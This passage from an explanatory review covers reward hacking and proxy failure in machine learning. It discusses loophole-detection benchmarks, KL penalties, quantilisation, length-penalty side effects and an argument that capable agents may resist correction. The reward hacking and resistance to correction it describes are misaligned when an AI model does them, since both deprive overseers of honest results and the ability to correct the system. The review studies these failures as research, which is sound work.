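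A drop in performance on outside data shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. To find it, researchers can change a suspected shortcut and hold everything else fixed, as they did by moving markers between X-rays. If the prediction changes when the right answer has not, the model relies on the shortcut. This test requires researchers to already suspect a particular shortcut and to change it without affecting anything else, which is sometimes hard. For example, shortening an answer to test for length bias may also remove useful facts.

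*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can automatically record whether a model uses them. The method works in many kinds of task, whereas earlier tests of reward hacking usually covered only one, such as coding or chess. But it detects only the use of planted loopholes, and a model that ignores those may still find others.

Engineers can also compare the average proxy and the average target at successive training checkpoints. This is safer than relying on the correlation among the highest-scoring outputs, which can weaken while the target is still rising. The comparison of averages revealed the collapse in the coding experiment with three loopholes.

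When cheating is rare, most of the runs an automatic detector flags can be false alarms. For example, if a detector catches 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, 77% of flagged runs are real cases when 30% of all runs involve cheating. When only 1% involve cheating, that share falls to about 7%.

### Better labels and better proxies

When the label is wrong, the obvious remedy is to change it, as the makers of the health-cost algorithm did. The main difficulty is getting the data, because someone has to record the better outcome. Leaving out features that make a biased label more harmful is easier, but it also discards any information those features contain about the target.

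Combining several measures helps to the extent that their errors are independent. If each of k measures has its own error with variance e, and they all share another error with variance s, their average has an error variance of s + e/k. When s and e are both 1, using ten measures instead of one cuts the error variance from 2 to 1.1, but adding more measures can't reduce it below 1. Ten measures of medical spending, for example, would all share any error caused by access to care.

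Sometimes people have to choose among many candidate proxies. An online company may care about how much customers will spend over several years, but it cannot wait that long to decide whether to keep a new checkout page. Companies often look back at past experiments and choose a faster measure whose changes matched those in the long-term measure.

Each experiment estimates the changes in the proxy and the real objective from the same customers, so the two estimates share some chance error. If the group that saw the new page happened to include more big spenders, both measures would look better. The observed covariance between the estimated changes is Σ + Ω, where Σ is the covariance of the true changes and Ω is the covariance of the chance errors. Several statistical methods remove Ω to improve the estimate of Σ. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) shows that removing Ω can nevertheless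 lead a company to pick a worse proxy.

In Provenzano's example, proxy A has Σ = 1.0 and Ω = 1.0, and proxy B, which is worse, has Σ = 0.8 and Ω = 0.4. Their observed covariances (Σ + Ω) are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting Ω reduces the gap to 0.2. The company knows Ω precisely because it has data on millions of customers, but it estimates the observed covariances from a limited number of experiments. Subtracting Ω leaves the error in those estimates unchanged while shrinking the gap to a quarter of its size, so ranking A and B as reliably as before the subtraction takes 16 times as many experiments.

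The example assumes that better proxies also have larger shared errors. Provenzano tested this on 262 past experiments and 69 candidate proxies from one consumer platform. To remove the chance errors common to both measurements, Provenzano split the customers in each experiment into two random halves and measured the proxy on one half and the slow outcome on the other. The proxies that agreed best with the slow outcome across the two halves tended to have larger shared errors, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

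Simulations based on the same data then measured how often each method put two candidates in the right order:

| Method | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Mild correction, for noise in the proxy only | 85.4% |
| No correction | 81.7% |
| Most aggressive correction, removing all of Ω | 64.3% |

When the simulation set the shared error to zero, the uncorrected method fell to 60.2% and did worse than all but one of the corrections. A company should therefore check whether the shared error carries useful information before removing it.

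The evidence comes from one platform, and a few of its 262 experiments dominated the records so heavily that, for a typical candidate, the full set was worth only about ten experiments. On experiments kept out of the ranking, the methods finished in nearly the predicted order, but no single difference was statistically significant. Testing changes on the same customers used to choose them can also exaggerate their payoff. When Provenzano did this, the uncorrected method's apparent reward more than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.562.

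This way of choosing a proxy needs a large archive of experiments that measured the long-term outcome. It also cannot show whether the proxy will keep working once teams start designing products to raise it.

### Training that resists shortcuts

Group-robust training divides the data into groups and minimises the error in the group where the model does worst, min_θ max_g L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) is the average error in group g. In the earlier scanner example, the printed tag matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases and the clinical sign matched it in 85%. If the groups are "tag right" and "tag wrong", a model that follows the tag scores 100% in the first and 0% in the second, while a model that follows the sign scores 85% in both, so group-robust training favours the sign.

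This method lowers accuracy at the original hospital by ten percentage points. It also requires someone to suspect the tag and record each patient's group. The "tag wrong" group contains only 500 of every 10,000 patients, so a large model may memorise them instead of learning the sign.

Invariant risk minimisation needs data from several environments, such as hospitals, but nobody has to name the shortcut. It looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. If the tag is right 95% of the time at one hospital and 50% at another, the best way to use it differs between them, so the method should reject it. The sign is right 85% of the time at both, so the method can keep it. But if both hospitals assigned patients to scanners in the same way, the tag would look as stable as the sign.

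Neither method has reliably beaten ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including these two, on seven sets of images. Each test used images from a source not used in training. Under the same conditions, ordinary training matched or beat the alternatives, with an average accuracy of 67.0%.

Ordinary training can still rely on shortcuts. Its accuracy was 52.0% on coloured handwritten digits, a two-way choice where guessing would score about 50%, and 47.2% on wildlife photographs from new locations. The special methods added little when nobody knew what would change.

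The same study found that results depend heavily on how researchers choose the final model. Developers usually train several versions and keep the one that does best on held-out data. If that data comes from the original hospital, this method of selection will favour a version that relies on the scanner tag, whichever training method produced it. Choosing with data from the new hospital avoids this, but that data can then no longer serve as an independent test.

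Special training methods can improve results when people know which groups matter and have examples of them, as they did by a large margin for photographs of blond men. Otherwise, collecting counterexamples is probably more useful, although some models need far more of them than others.

### Limiting how hard the model optimises

Few proxies are guaranteed to stay safe however hard a model optimises them. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, across all policies, including those that make random choices, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Both rewards are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so if neither is constant and they don't point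 the same way, some change in the policy raises one and lowers the other.

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but training may not find it. Engineers can therefore still benefit from an imperfect proxy if they limit how far they optimise it.

**Early stopping** ends training before performance on the real objective falls. Watching the training loss does not work, because the loss can keep improving while the model exploits the reward. *EvalStop* proposes a system that stops runs using separate measures of quality, for companies that train many models on shared computers. Without such a system, a person has to monitor each run. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule avoids measuring the true reward during training, but loses reward by stopping early.

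**A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour** lets training continue but discourages large changes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that, with the usual KL penalty multiplied by a strength λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward.

If two answers start out equally likely and one scores two points higher, that answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other when λ is 1, and about 3,000 times as likely when λ is 0.25. The formula is the same whether the two points reflect better quality or an error in the reward model, so the penalty limits good and bad changes alike.

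*MONA* (2025) points out that distance from the original model is not directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Choosing λ is also difficult when the people in charge cannot detect reward hacking as it happens. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty has a better guarantee, but they still had to measure the true reward to find the best strength. If the penalty is too strong, the model gains little from extra computation, as *From Curiosity to Caution* argues for best-of-n selection.

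A milder form of best-of-n selection chooses among the candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian et al., 2026) found that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor.

**Quantilisation**, which Jessica Taylor proposed, also replaces the single best option with a random choice. A 0.1-quantiliser takes a set of ordinary actions, such as those people would take, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top 10%. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of choosing at random from the whole set, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015).

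Suppose people's actions have an average proxy score of 5 and an average hidden harm of 0.1, for a true value of 4.9. If the top 10% of actions have an average score of 8, their average hidden harm is at most 0.1 × 10 = 1, so their average true value is at least 7. If the top 1% have an average score of 9, their average hidden harm could be as high as 0.1 × 100 = 10, so their average true value could be as low as −1. Selecting from the top 1% instead of the top 10% therefore raises the average proxy score by 1 but lowers the guaranteed minimum true value by 8.

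*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action's true value. Without that limit, large hidden benefits in some actions could cancel large hidden harms in others, making the average look safe. A quantiliser might then select mostly harmful actions.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three games, comparing them with maximisers, which were trained to maximise a faulty proxy, and with agents that imitated people. In one game, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so the maximiser leaned over and fell. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they kept the best 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games,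 including a pinball game that was the only one where the guarantee applied.

The method's main drawback is the number of demonstrations it needs. Carey and a volunteer spent about four hours producing 3,835 for the hopping game, and the best 1% of these is about 38. The method also performs poorly in repeated games, as MIRI notes. If a 0.1-quantiliser makes five separate choices in a row, a harmful sequence could become up to 100,000 times as likely.

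Another version for reinforcement learning keeps the agent in states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose 1,000 states have an observed reward of at least 0.8, but 50 of them have a faulty signal and a true reward of zero. An agent that visits all 1,000 equally often gets an average true reward of at least 0.76, while an agent that maximises observed reward might stay in one faulty state and get zero. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) warns that such guarantees depend heavily on assumptions, including how common high-reward states are. Agents may also have to spend much of their time travelling between those states.

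Choosing the cut-off for quantilisation remains a problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the method risky because making it more selective seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

### When correcting one bias feeds another

Reward models often favour long answers, so engineers may subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) found that this penalty can push a model towards a different bias.

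They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using an existing reward model and a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
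| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the correction worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the fall.

The cause is less clear from the experiment. Lamparth and colleagues think training shifted towards confidence because the reward model favours it too. But a demand for shorter answers could remove hedging and useful working even with a perfect reward model. Training another copy of the model with a reward for brevity alone would help separate the two explanations.

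A simplified calculation shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose the reward model gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence. In the original model's answers, length and confidence are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have correlation c. With a KL penalty of λ = 1, training raises average length and average confidence by 1 + c each. If engineers remove the reward for length, training changes average length by c and average confidence by 1.

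If longer answers tend to hedge more, c might be −0.5. Removing the reward for length then doubles the rise in confidence, from 0.5 to 1. If c is +0.5, the same correction reduces the rise from 1.5 to 1. The correction's effect therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on the reward.

For this reason, testing the corrected reward on a fixed collection of answers is not enough. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward and the same correction can give identical results on every such test but four different outcomes after training, depending on the starting model:

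- quality improves and no other bias changes
- quality improves but another bias changes
- another bias changes and quality does not improve
- quality falls because the correction removed something useful

Measuring quality and other biases in the trained models' new answers distinguishes the four outcomes. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the collection would not help, because the collection does not represent those new answers.

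Published work rarely includes these measurements. Of 30 studies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, 13 did not measure quality after training, and 12 reported that it improved but did not adequately track other biases. In the other five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of them the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests.

One published correction for length bias appeared to reduce the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but this was measured across pooled answers to many different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, four leading reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original.

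Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and flattery in each. This requires extra training runs, or at least extra best-of-n selection, and a bias that nobody measures could still grow.

### Training against many requirements

If every proxy leaves something out, using many might cover more of the target. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposed treating the target as a large family of requirements. Each requirement has its own measure of error, set of situations and threshold for acceptable error. Developers train a model on some requirements and test it on others.

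The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Suppose model A has an imitation error of 0.10 and a collision error of 0.30 in hazardous situations, while model B has errors of 0.20 and 0.05. If hazards make up 1% of driving, the weighted averages are 0.102 for A and about 0.199 for B, so ordinary training favours A. If the acceptable errors are 0.25 for imitation and 0.10 for collisions, only B passes, because reducing the imitation error below its limit cannot make up for collisions.

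Thresholds also reduce the incentive to push any one proxy to extremes. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the model would earn no further reward for happiness above a set level, which it would reach before sacrificing all the beauty.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough. Suppose developers want 95% confidence that a model violates no more than 5% of the requirements by more than 0.1, on an error scale from 0 to 1. They can draw 120 new requirements at random and test each one on 35 new examples, for a total of 4,200 examples. If the model passes all 120 tests, developers can have that confidence. A model that only just satisfies its thresholds would almost certainly fail at least one test by chance, so it needs to satisfy them with some margin.

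Training is harder. A method called proxy-boosting repeatedly trains a model, finds the requirements it handles worst and gives them more weight in the next round. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time it runs. For 100 requirements and a margin of 0.1, a theorem guarantees success with 95% confidence after training about 24,000 models, one per round. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the paper proposing the method reports no experiments.

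The training guarantee assumes that a single model could satisfy every requirement with some margin, and that each round of training produces a good enough model. It covers only the requirements used in training. It remains an open problem how many requirements training must include before the model will also satisfy new ones.

Testing also cannot find a gap that the whole family shares. If no requirement covers beauty, a model can meet them all and still destroy it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent to propose requirements. This would save labour, but they recognise that the agent might have the same blind spots as the trained model.

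*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains a policy against every reward sufficiently correlated with the true one. Engineers have to decide how strong that correlation is. This training also reduces the reward the policy earns, because it guards against errors that the real proxy may not have.

### Is a limit on optimisation necessary?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument has five steps:

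1. Training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and algorithms stop short of the best solution.
2. The objective never perfectly captures what developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation, such gaps can make the real outcome worse. Whether they do depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large values of the target.
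4. Nobody can write the target as a formula, so nobody can know this in advance.
5. A capable agent may resist correction, so crossing the breaking point could be irreversible.

The first two steps are sound, but an imperfect model is not necessarily harmful. Maier and colleagues describe harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default for general-purpose AI because its errors could grow in so many ways, but not knowing what the errors will be does not establish that harm is the default. The limited tests by Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed rewards, although the target and the error may not be independent.

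The fourth step conflates writing down a target with measuring it. People can often recognise a good answer without having a formula for one. Gao and colleagues could predict the effect of stronger optimisation because they could measure the target with their "gold" model. The claim that the breaking point is unpredictable is much stronger where no such measure exists.

Developers also do not need to predict the breaking point if they can notice when a model has passed it and restore an earlier version. For example, a company that saves regular copies of a chatbot can return to an earlier one when answers get worse. The case for setting a limit in advance therefore depends mostly on the fifth step, that some failures cannot be undone. Maier and colleagues assume that capable agents will tend to preserve themselves and gain resources whatever their goals, and they cite critics who dispute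 that this is inevitable.

Even if a limit is necessary, the argument does not establish where it should be. If nobody knows the breaking point, nobody can show that a particular limit is below it. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or using smaller models, but do not specify how early or how small. Both suggestions also increase errors listed in the first step of the argument, since a smaller model can represent less and a shorter run ends further from the best solution. A limit set too low would give up benefits, such as better medical predictions, without preventing any harm.

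A more practical approach is to increase optimisation in steps and measure the target after each one, taking smaller steps when mistakes would be harder to reverse. This takes labour at every step and slows development. It works only if the target declines gradually enough for people to notice before the damage becomes permanent.
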